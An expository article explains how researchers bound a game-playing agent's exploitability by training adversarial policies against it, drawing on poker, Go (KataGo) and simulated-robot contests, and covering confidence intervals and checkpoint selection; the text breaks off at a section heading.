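# Adversarial policies as an empirical lower bound on a game-playing agent's exploitability

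## Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is how much it loses, on average, to the opponent that does best against it, relative to the result that optimal play would have guaranteed. It is a worst-case measure over every opponent the rules allow, whereas a win rate or rating depends on which opponents the agent has played. Computers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but this is infeasible in full-size no-limit poker or Go. Researchers instead freeze the agent, train a second program to beat it, and treat that program's winnings as a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The frozen agent is called the victim, and the program trained to beat it is called the adversary, or adversarial policy. Researchers have built adversaries against agents that play poker, chess and Go, and agents that control simulated robots.

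### Policies and the game value

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum when counted in chips, and so are chess and Go if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the player can observe. A poker player sees two private cards, the shared cards and the betting, but not the opponent's hand, so the policy must give the same action probabilities for all deals that differ only in that hand. Such a group of indistinguishable states is called an information set, or more loosely a decision point. Once both players have chosen policies, every possible ending of the game has a definite probability. The expected payoff u(A, B) is the average of what policy A wins from policy B at those endings, weighted by their probabilities.

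*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a guessing game. One player, the Hider, puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. The other, the Chooser, picks a hand and keeps what is in it. A Chooser who always picks the same hand can end up with nothing, because a Hider who knows the habit will use the other one. If she instead picks left with probability 2/3, she averages 2/3 of a coin whether the Hider uses his left hand (1 × 2/3) or his right (2 × 1/3). The Hider can likewise hold his average loss to 2/3 of a coin, whatever she does, by using his left hand with probability 2/3. So 2/3 is both the highest average she can guarantee and the lowest he can hold her to.

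That they always coincide is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann established in 1928, as Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, recounts. For any finite two-player zero-sum game there is a number v, the game value, such that

max over A of (min over B of u(A, B)) = min over B of (max over A of u(A, B)) = v.

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second replies with full knowledge of it. On the right, the order is reversed. The equality means that a player with an optimal policy loses nothing by announcing it in advance, provided the individual random draws stay secret. An adversary can study a particular victim for as long as its makers' resources allow, but it would gain nothing from this if the victim's policy were optimal.

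The value is zero if the game is the same for both players, but otherwise it need not be. The Hider loses 2/3 of a coin a game even if he plays perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) proved that the dealer has a significant advantage in heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet.

### Equilibrium and best response

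A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that does as well as possible against that opponent. Nash defined an equilibrium point in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) as a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. He proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium point.

The definition covers any number of players, but in two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy also guarantees its player the game value against any opponent. Nash noted that the equilibrium points of these games are exactly the pairs of "good strategies" of the older theory, meaning the policies with this guarantee. With three or more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, a player who follows one part of an equilibrium in general has no such guarantee, so exploitability is clearest in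 the two-player zero-sum case.

An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, but it may win little more than that from a weak opponent. A best response wins as much as possible from a particular opponent, often by playing in a way that another opponent could exploit heavily.

### Exploitability

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, state the definition in the form that is most convenient for thinking about adversaries:

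exploitability(agent) = max over opponents of u(opponent, agent) − v(opponent),

where v(opponent) is the game value from the opponent's seat. In words, it is the agent's worst-case loss relative to equilibrium play. The figure cannot be negative, because the opponent always has the option of an equilibrium policy, which earns at least v(opponent). It is zero exactly when the agent's own policy guarantees the game value. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, write the same quantity from the agent's side, as the game value minus what the agent earns against a best response.

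Subtracting the value of the game separates losses caused by poor play from losses caused by a disadvantageous position. In hold'em, for example, a perfect player loses money over time to an equally perfect dealer because the dealer has the better position, not because the player's policy is flawed.

For example, an agent might play rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0.

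| Opponent always plays | Wins against | Loses to | Average result for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | rock, 0.5 | scissors, 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Rock | scissors, 0.2 | paper, 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | paper, 0.3 | rock, 0.5 | −0.2 |

An opponent could also mix its moves, but its result would be an average of the three numbers in the last column, which cannot exceed the largest. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 per game. If the agent played each move a third of the time, every entry in the last column would be zero, and so would its exploitability. If it always played rock, paper would win every game and its exploitability would be 1, the maximum. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that any deterministic policy for this game is maximally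 exploitable.

Against someone who always plays scissors, the agent wins an average of 0.2 a game, so a long match between the two would not reveal its weakness. An equilibrium opponent would not reveal it either, because it plays the three moves with equal probability and averages exactly zero. The player who always chooses paper wins the full 0.3 a game from this agent, but that strategy is poor in general because it would lose every game to scissors.

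### How papers report the figure

Most games have two distinct seats, and an agent needs a policy for each. The usual total across both seats is NashConv. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as how far the agent's payoff falls below the game value against a best response, summed over both seats. Many authors, including Timbers and colleagues, use the word exploitability only for half of NashConv. Rudolph and colleagues describe this half as what a worst-case opponent earns per game, on average, if it plays half its games in each seat.

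Summing over both seats lets us compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game. One seat's game value is the negative of the other's, so the two cancel, and NashConv is the sum of what the two best responses win. This is useful in poker, where the value of most variants is unknown.

The factor of two easily causes confusion. A poker agent that folds every hand loses only its forced bets, which in hold'em are half a big blind (the standard unit of stakes) in one seat and one big blind in the other. Timbers and colleagues list this agent with a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds, while Johanson and colleagues list it with an exploitability of 750 milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind, per game. Both figures describe the same loss, but the first is summed over the two seats and the second is averaged. The rock-paper-scissors agent, using its one policy in both seats, has a NashConv of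 0.6, or 0.3 when halved.

Software does not always follow the halved convention. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of opponent modelling in small poker games, takes NashConv from OpenSpiel, a standard library of games for this research, and divides it by two. Papers occasionally use other variants. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two seats' figures instead of their sum or average. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) measures each best responder's gain relative to what that seat currently earns, not relative to the game value. Its figures for each seat can therefore differ from those measured against the game value, but the sum is the same because the two seats' current earnings cancel, as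 their game values do.

### Self-play and tree search

Many of the agents that adversaries target learned by self-play, which means playing against themselves or their own earlier versions. In the simplest procedure, a neural network starts out playing more or less at random and plays both sides. After each batch of games, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that led to good results more likely. The adjusted network then plays both sides of the next batch, so its opponent improves as it does, and the method needs no human games. One reason self-play may stop short of equilibrium is that the learner meets only the opponents its own training produces.

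Strong chess and Go programs add tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rated highly or that gave good results in earlier simulations. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position and uses the network's estimate of the outcome there to update the running average of every position along the way. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often the search followed each branch. The usual measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions the program examines per move. During training, the search and the network improve each other. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess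 and Go, fitting the network to predict both the share of visits each move received and the final result of the game.

When an agent combines a network with search, the policy under test is the two together. The same network will often choose different moves with one search visit per move than with a thousand, so these are two policies, each with its own exploitability.

### The cost of an exact figure

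When the agent's policy is fixed, finding a best response is a problem with a single decision-maker, because the agent's moves can be treated as chance events, like the deal of the cards. Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional way to solve it, a recursive walk over the game tree from the opponent's point of view. At each ending, the walk multiplies the opponent's payoff by the probability that the cards and the agent's policy lead there, and sums these products over all the hands the agent might hold. Moving back towards the root, it adds the values of the branches where chance or the agent acts, and keeps the highest value where the opponent acts. The value at the root is what a best response wins from the opponent's seat. A second walk computes the value for the other seat.

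The best-response calculation has to walk the whole game tree because, at each of the opponent's turns, it must compare the values of all the available moves, and each value depends on everything beneath that move. Sampling typical games isn't enough, because the agent may make a large blunder at the end of a line that its ordinary opponents never enter. With hidden cards, the opponent has to pick one action without knowing which hand it faces, and the value of that action also depends on how the agent would have played every possible hand up to that point. If the agent is deterministic, the calculation can skip the moves the agent never makes, but it must still include every move open to the opponent.

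Exact exploitability is easy to compute for small games. Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy poker game that researchers use as a standard test, has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of information sets each. The method has stayed essentially the same since then. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, still computes exact NashConv by querying the network at every information set and then running the best-response calculation over the full game tree.

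Computing exploitability exactly is only just feasible for limit hold'em. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 3.19 × 10^14 decision points in the game, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only by an interchange of suits. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10^17 game states in the full tree and estimated that visiting them all one by one would take ten years at three billion states a second. They cut this to 76 days on one processor, or a little over a day on 72. The largest part of the saving came from walking the tree of public events only and handling all of a player's possible hands together at each point, so that the program looks up the agent's policy once instead of up to 1,326 times. Merging equivalent suits shrank that tree by a further factor of about 21. The result is still exact because the shortcuts reorder or share the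 arithmetic without omitting any of it.

Such shortcuts are not enough for no-limit hold'em, where a player may bet any whole number of dollars up to their entire stack. Johanson counted 6.4 × 10^161 decision points in the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, which has $20,000 stacks and a $100 big blind. Merging equivalent hands leaves 2.8 × 10^160, which papers usually round to 10^160. Visiting them all at three billion a second would take more than 10^143 years.

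*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the number of legal positions on a 19-by-19 Go board as about 2.08 × 10^170. The game tree is far larger, because the same position can arise by many different routes and the rule against repeating an earlier position makes the legal moves depend on the route.

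## Turning an adversary's results into a lower bound

A victim's exploitability depends on the best opponent the rules allow, and no adversary can do better than that opponent. So an adversary's average winnings, minus the game value, cannot exceed the victim's exploitability. To prove this, let V be the victim, A the adversary and v the game value from the adversary's seat.

1. The adversary plays by the rules, so A is one of the policies that compete for the title of best response.
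2. No policy earns more against V than the best response does, so u(A, V) ≤ max over B of u(B, V).
3. Subtracting v from both sides gives u(A, V) − v ≤ max over B of u(B, V) − v, and the right-hand side is the exploitability of V.

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses this argument for a simple poker opponent. Because the opponent plays a legal strategy, it cannot win more on average than the worst-case opponent would. The proof does not depend on how the adversary was found, so a simple hand-written rule gives as valid a bound as a neural network trained for months, though probably a lower one.

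Timbers and colleagues note that the bound equals the exploitability only if the adversary is a best response. Otherwise, it is lower than the exploitability by how much more a best response would win against this victim than the adversary did.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors agent chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Paper earns 0.3 a game against it and rock loses 0.1, so an opponent that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40% earns 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. The game value is zero, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.14, which is a little less than half the true figure of 0.3. An opponent that never plays paper loses between 0.1 and 0.2 a game, which gives a negative lower bound. Such a bound is true of every agent because exploitability is never negative. When an adversary earns less than the game value, the best available bound is therefore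 zero.

### From win rates to exploitability

Papers on Go usually report how often the adversary won. To convert this, score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that a player's expected payoff is its probability of winning. Suppose that draws are impossible and that under perfect play the first player wins with probability w. The second player then wins with probability 1 − w. A player who takes each seat in half the games has an average value of (w + 1 − w)/2 = 1/2, whatever w is. If an adversary wins with probability p₁ from the first seat and p₂ from the second, then

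exploitability ≥ (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 1/2,

where exploitability means the average over the two seats, or half of NashConv.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, at 4,096 visits per move. If the two programs alternated colours, the lower bound on KataGo's exploitability is 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473. The maximum is 0.5, for an adversary that wins every game. If a loss counts as −1 instead of 0, the bound is 0.946 and the maximum is 1.

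In Go, the larger number is also the minimum share of theoretically winnable games that KataGo lost. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5, and the half point rules out ties. A finite game with no draws, hidden information or chance is a forced win for one side, although nobody knows which colour that is on a full-size board with this komi. KataGo played 500 games as each colour and lost 973 in total. At most 500 of those losses came with the theoretically losing colour, so it lost at least 473 of the 500 games that perfect play would have won, or 94.6%.

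Chess has draws, which count as half a win. An adversary that wins 30% of its games, draws 60% and loses 10% scores 0.6 on average, so its opponent's exploitability is at least 0.1. Counting only the wins would still give a valid but weaker bound, which here would be zero.

### Attacks from a single seat

An adversary that plays only one seat tests only the victim's policy for the other seat. Its bound is its win rate minus w, the first seat's win rate under optimal play, or minus 1 − w if it plays second. Computing the bound therefore requires knowing w, which symmetry determines in a game such as rock-paper-scissors. In an asymmetric game whose value is unknown, even an adversary that wins every game may be winning only as often as optimal play from its seat would guarantee.

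Rudolph and colleagues give the values of the five games for which they compute exact exploitability. In Dark Hex, two players try to connect opposite edges of a three-by-three board without seeing each other's stones. Phantom tic-tac-toe also hides the opponent's moves. In either game, a player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, or under "abrupt" rules loses the turn. In Liar's Dice, the players bid on dice they can only partly see. The last column shows what would follow if an adversary won every game as first player, with wins scored as 1 and losses as −1.

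| Game | Value to the first player | Exploitability shown by winning every game |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Dark Hex, abrupt rules | 0.384 | 0.616 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt rules | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Dark Hex | 1.000 | 0 |

The first player in ordinary Dark Hex wins every game under perfect play, so a victim that always loses from the second seat has made no mistake that changed the result. Without the middle column, this case would look the same as Liar's Dice, where a victim with the same record would have a nearly worthless policy. Some of the simulated-robot contests have the same ambiguity, such as one in which a humanoid tries to run past another that blocks its way.

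Wang and colleagues also tried some very simple attacks on KataGo, including one that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. This attack won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, which they rate at about the level of a top-100 European player. Most of its wins came from komi, and it almost never won as Black, so it won less than a quarter of its games over both colours and the bound is zero. Losing so often to random moves is plainly a weakness, but the inequality gives no evidence of it while the game's value is unknown. If someone proved that Black wins with perfect play, the same 45% would show an exploitability of at least 0.45 in KataGo's play as Black.

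Attacking both seats removes the problem, because the unknown value cancels as it does in NashConv. The sum of the adversary's average winnings in the two seats is therefore a lower bound on NashConv, even if the adversary loses in one seat. If it wins 300 milliblinds a hand as dealer and loses 100 in the other seat, the victim's NashConv is at least 200 and its exploitability, which is half of NashConv, is at least 100. Poker matches alternate the seats, so the adversary's average winnings per hand over a match already equal half the sum.

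The two seats can also have different adversaries, since each seat has its own best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained a separate best response for each seat.

### How many games the bound rests on

The proof is about expected winnings, but a match gives only a sample of actual winnings. An adversary with a true win rate of 50% will sometimes win 30 games out of 50. Researchers therefore need to base any claim about the victim on the lowest win rate that is reasonably consistent with the results.

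The usual way to bound a win probability from a record of wins and losses is the Clopper-Pearson interval. The lower end of the 95% interval is the win probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. After n wins in n games, it is the p for which pⁿ = 0.025. Wang and colleagues apply this to ELF OpenGo, an earlier Go program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Since 0.8316²⁰ ≈ 0.025, this record supports a win rate of at least 83.16%. An adversary with the same record would likewise support an exploitability of at least 0.33, rather than the 0.5 implied by a 100% win rate.

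The same calculation gives the following for Wang and colleagues' adversary against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and at ten million:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Bound from the win rate | Bound from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% | 0.473 | 0.461 |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% | 0.22 | 0.075 |

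Accounting for sampling error barely changes the first result but reduces the second by two thirds. With 50 games, an adversary has to win at least 33 for the interval to lie entirely above one half and support any exploitability. With 1,000 games, 532 wins are enough. Playing more games at ten million visits would have taken a lot of computation, because a single move at that setting takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

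Results from the two colours can be pooled if the adversary plays the same number of games with each. If it wins more often with one colour, the total number of wins varies less than the formula assumes, so the interval is slightly wider than necessary.

A few very large pots can dominate average winnings in poker. Lisý and Bowling estimate exploitability as their opponent's average winnings and give a 95% interval with each estimate. To reduce the effect of luck without changing the expected result, they use duplicate play, in which the programs replay the same cards with the seats exchanged. They also replace the result for the victim's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held after the same betting. Together, these techniques narrow the intervals by about 20%, which would otherwise require playing over 50% more hands.

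### Picking the best adversary

Training produces a series of saved versions of the adversary, called checkpoints, and researchers want to report the strongest. They pick the one that scores best in test games, but that checkpoint was probably lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its strength on average.

Suppose 20 adversary checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50%, which shows no exploitability, and each plays 50 test games. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. There is also a 28% chance that at least one wins 33 or more games, enough for its 95% interval to exclude 50%. That interval is valid for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but not for one selected for having the best score of the 20.

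The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of games and measure it with another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the second set's average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's true average result. Wang and colleagues used 50 games per checkpoint to plot training progress, but about 1,050 to report the strongest checkpoint's results. Even if those 1,050 included the original 50, less than a twentieth of them could have influenced the choice.

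Averaging over checkpoints is another way to avoid the problem. Timbers and colleagues report the mean over the last five updates of the adversary's network, and *Beyond Reasoning* gives a rolling average of the last ten evaluations. In a two-player zero-sum game, such an average is still a valid lower bound, because an adversary would earn it by picking one of the checkpoints at random before each game, which is also a legal policy. However, this bound will usually be lower than the one the best checkpoint could have given.

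Training several adversaries by different methods and keeping the best is sound in principle, because the largest of several lower bounds is also a lower bound. But the largest of several estimates tends to be too high, because picking the largest favors estimates that erred upward. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for games with thousands of agents, measures how much one agent could gain by deviating from the policy that all the others follow. It trains three responses, each by a different method, takes the best, and estimates the gain over 1,000 episodes. If the three were equally good and the same episodes were used to choose the best and report its gain, the result would be too high by about 0.85 of a standard error on average.

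Choosing among agents instead of adversaries creates the opposite problem, since the agent with the lowest measured exploitability was probably lucky too. Rudolph and colleagues guarded against this when comparing training algorithms. They chose the five best settings for each algorithm in a first round of training runs, then reported results from new agents trained with those settings from fresh random seeds.

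### Conditions for a valid bound

The adversary must win by legal moves alone. In 2022, Lan and colleagues showed that KataGo, with fewer than 50 visits, plays badly after someone adds two carefully chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that in the altered record, KataGo itself played a poor move on the previous turn. They add that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. No Go player can dictate an opponent's moves, so such results do not bound exploitability.

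The adversary also may not use information that the rules hide from it. An adversary that could see the rock-paper-scissors agent's choice before making its own would win every game, even if the agent's exploitability were zero. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, computes exploitability for bidders in takeover auctions, each with private estimates of what the target company is worth. Naboulsi warns that a programming error that leaked one bidder's estimates to the other would "silently invalidate exploitability", meaning that the program would still print a number and the number would look normal.

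By contrast, the adversary may know the victim's policy, because exploitability is a maximum over all policies, including those that nobody would think of without studying the victim. It may know how likely the victim is to make each move in each situation, but not how the victim's random choices will turn out in the current game. Lisý and Bowling had to take care over this because some poker programs choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet. The adversary can only estimate such a program's action probabilities by sampling its response many times. The move that the program actually makes must then come from a new, independent sample, or the adversary would know something about it in advance.

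An adversary that models the victim incorrectly still gives a valid lower bound. Timbers and colleagues point out that planning with a substitute for the victim's real policy will usually make the adversary play worse, but whatever it wins from the real victim counts. Wang and colleagues' adversary looked ahead assuming that KataGo would not search, and its results against KataGo with search still give a valid bound.

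The victim must not change during the test games. If it keeps learning, the adversary's average result is a lower bound only on the average exploitability of the versions it played, and may not hold for the latest one. The adversary can change, because no version of it can win more on average than a best response would. But if it adapts to earlier results, the games are no longer independent, and the simple confidence intervals do not apply.

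Finally, the program in the test must be the same as the one in the claim, including its search settings. Wang and colleagues' edge attack had little success once KataGo used four visits per move, so its wins against KataGo without search are not evidence that the program people normally play is exploitable. The number of search threads also matters. For the games at ten million visits, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 threads in parallel to save time. They note that more threads tend to weaken play at a given number of visits, so the 72% result strictly applies only to KataGo with 1,024 threads.

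Modifying the victim can create new weaknesses. Wang and colleagues altered KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe. One adversary learned to set up positions in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. This adversary consistently beat the altered KataGo but lost to the original. The team also tested their main adversary against the original, to check that it was not relying on the alteration, and the 97.3% came from those games.

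The bound also depends on the rules. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, while computer rules score the board as it stands. Wang and colleagues used computer rules, which KataGo had trained on, and set KataGo to follow them, so their bounds apply to Go under those rules.

### What an upper bound would require

One successful opponent is enough for a lower bound. An upper bound is a claim about every opponent, including those that nobody has built.

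Suppose researchers tested the rock-paper-scissors agent only against opponents that mix rock and scissors. There are infinitely many of these and they all lose, but the agent's exploitability would still be 0.3 however many the researchers tried. Failed attacks on a Go program are uninformative in the same way if the training methods behind them all miss the same winning strategies. Statistical inference doesn't solve this problem, because a sample of opponents gives information about typical opponents, while exploitability depends on the one that does best against the agent. The adversaries that researchers train also aren't a random sample.

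Every game has a trivial upper bound on exploitability, which is the largest possible loss. In Go this is 0.5, so KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability between 0.461 and 0.5, which leaves little uncertainty. For a program that has resisted every attack, the range is still 0 to 0.5. In no-limit poker the trivial bound is the player's entire stack, which is too large to be useful.

Getting below the trivial bound requires either traversing the whole game tree or proving a tighter bound. A proof is possible for very simple agents, such as the poker player Lisý and Bowling consider, which always calls. Because it never folds or raises, an opponent gains nothing by betting early. The opponent's best plan is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win. The opponent has such a hand half the time, wins three quarters of those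 bets and loses the rest, for an average gain of a quarter of a stack per hand. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. This argument covers every opponent because the agent's behaviour is so simple, and nobody has a comparable argument for a neural network with millions of parameters.

In *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Abe and Kaneko (2021) estimate exploitability from records of past games and prove limits on the error. They search for the best response only within a class of policies fixed in advance, so the proof does not cover opponents outside that class. They note that if the true best response is not in the class, their method cannot estimate the true exploitability.

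*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) writes the missing part of the exploitability as a separate term. Its algorithm solves a game by building up a pool of policies. The exploitability of the result is what the best responses in the pool can win, plus how much more the best responses in the whole game would win. Only the first term can be calculated from the pool alone. The second requires an exact best response to the policy that the algorithm produced, or a response whose value is certified to be within some ε of the best. With such certificates for both players, the total is accurate to within the sum of the two errors. The certificates are necessary even if the pool contains every policy needed for an equilibrium, because the algorithm may have mixed them in the wrong proportions.

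Naboulsi's largest auction is too big to enumerate, so it has no such certificate. Trained opponents could not gain a measurable amount against the best bidding policies there. Naboulsi reports this result as "a lower bound, not a Nash certificate", because the policies could still be exploitable by an amount too small for the method to detect, or in ways those opponents had not learned.

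## Training an adversary against a frozen agent

An adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability no matter how the adversary was found, so researchers who want a tighter bound look for an adversary that wins more. They usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to get higher rewards.

### The victim as part of the environment

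Reinforcement learning works best when one program acts in an environment whose rules stay the same. This condition fails when two programs learn at once, because the best move for each changes as the other learns. Freezing the victim gives the adversary a fixed environment to learn in.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write this out for a game in which both players act at every step. In state s, the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. The function T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of the next state, and R(s, a, b, s′) gives the adversary's reward when that state is s′. If the victim always follows the policy π, the adversary faces a problem that contains only its own actions:

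T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b) and R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′), where b is drawn from π(· | s).

The probability of moving from s to s′ after the adversary takes action a is then a sum over the victim's possible actions. Each term is the probability that the victim takes action b, multiplied by the probability that a and b together lead from s to s′. The victim's policy is now part of the environment, so the adversary faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. The optimal policy for this process is a best response to the victim.

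For the earlier rock-paper-scissors agent, the reduced problem has one state and three actions, with average rewards of 0.3 for paper, −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors. A learning program needs only to play each action often enough to identify paper as the one with the highest average reward. It does not need to mix its moves, because the agent will never adapt to it.

The reduction is exact, but solving the reduced problem may still be hard. Gleave and colleagues' adversary does not have access to T′, even if it has the rules of the game, because T′ depends on the victim's policy, which the adversary can observe only by playing. Some victims also keep a memory of earlier observations in the game. That memory is then a part of the state that the adversary cannot observe.

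The quantity that the adversary maximises in training can also differ slightly from the one in the bound. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries maximise the expected value of

∑ γᵗ R′(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with γ = 0.99,

so a win 100 steps from now counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of an immediate one. This favours quick wins over likely ones. The bound remains valid because it comes from counting wins in test games, but it may be a little lower than an undiscounted objective would have given.

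### The first adversarial policies

The term "adversarial policy" comes from Gleave and colleagues' study. They attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018, which control simulated robots in contests between two bodies. Each agent senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The study used four contests:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
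- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round platform, and the one still up when the other falls wins.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that plays a batch of games, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and reported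 the best.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker. The normal blocker, trained in the same self-play as the runner, won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

An opponent's unfamiliar appearance was not enough on its own to make the runner fail. To test this, the team tried a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all, and each won less than 1% of its games.

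The team then tested whether the adversary was getting in the runner's way. They "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a constant, typical starting position. The adversary's behaviour stayed the same, but the runner could no longer see it.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

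Hiding the opponent from the runner hurt its performance against a normal blocker but raised its win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

This is strong evidence that the runner plays badly against this opponent, but it does not measure the runner's exploitability. The adversary attacked from only one seat, and nobody knows how often the blocker would win if both sides played perfectly. If that rate is 86% or more, the normal blocker's weak play could explain the whole gap between its results and the adversary's. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the runner and its self-play opponent were not in equilibrium, which the data support. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the blocker could gain at least 0.86 − 0.47 = 0.39 by changing policy, so the NashConv of the pair is at least 0.39.

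Sumo is symmetric, so each side's value is one half, counting a draw as half a win. Falling loses, so Gleave and colleagues' adversary knelt in the centre instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, so that victim's exploitability is at least 0.38. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games. Ordinary self-play opponents did better against those two, so they give better bounds. All these figures apply to Gleave and colleagues' rules, which scored a fall before any contact as a loss. The victims had trained under Bansal and colleagues' rules, which scored it as a draw.

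The adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the observed values, but an ant's make up only 15. Ants are also harder to topple because they have four legs, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

### Giving the adversary better rewards

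A reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives the adversary little information about which moves helped, especially while it is losing nearly every time. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to attacking teams of cooperating agents, where almost all the early feedback is negative. The paper also describes how Wu and colleagues had earlier refined the attack by targeting the features of the victim's observations that its actions were most sensitive to.

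*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the adversary's reward function. One model generates several candidates from a description of the game. In sumo, these may include penalties for tilting and bonuses for unbalancing the opponent. The program briefly trains an adversary with each candidate, and a second language model selects the most successful one from the results. The first model is then given that candidate's results and generates improved versions. After several rounds, the program trains the adversary fully with the best reward function.

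A further stage identifies critical states, the moments when a mistake harms the victim most. The program finds them by replacing the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of moments and learning which replacements lower the victim's score most. It then gives the adversary extra reward for making the victim act unexpectedly in those states while changing what the victim sees as little as possible. Jiang and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier ones in several environments.

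Training of this kind uses information and interventions that the rules of the game forbid, including the victim's observations and control over some of its actions. The bound remains valid because the finished adversary acts only on its own observations. The invented reward does not invalidate the bound either, as long as the researchers report games won rather than reward earned. But it can loosen the bound if the policy that earns the most reward is not the one that wins most often.

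*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts which adversaries are allowed instead of changing their reward. The adversary must minimise the frozen victim's payoff, but its policy must also be a best response to some policy of the other player. In games where the players' interests partly coincide, this excludes an adversary that harms both players by acting in a way that would be irrational whatever its partner did. In a two-player zero-sum game, the restriction does not in principle weaken the strongest attack, because the strongest adversary is a best response to the victim and so already meets the requirement.

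### Approximate best response

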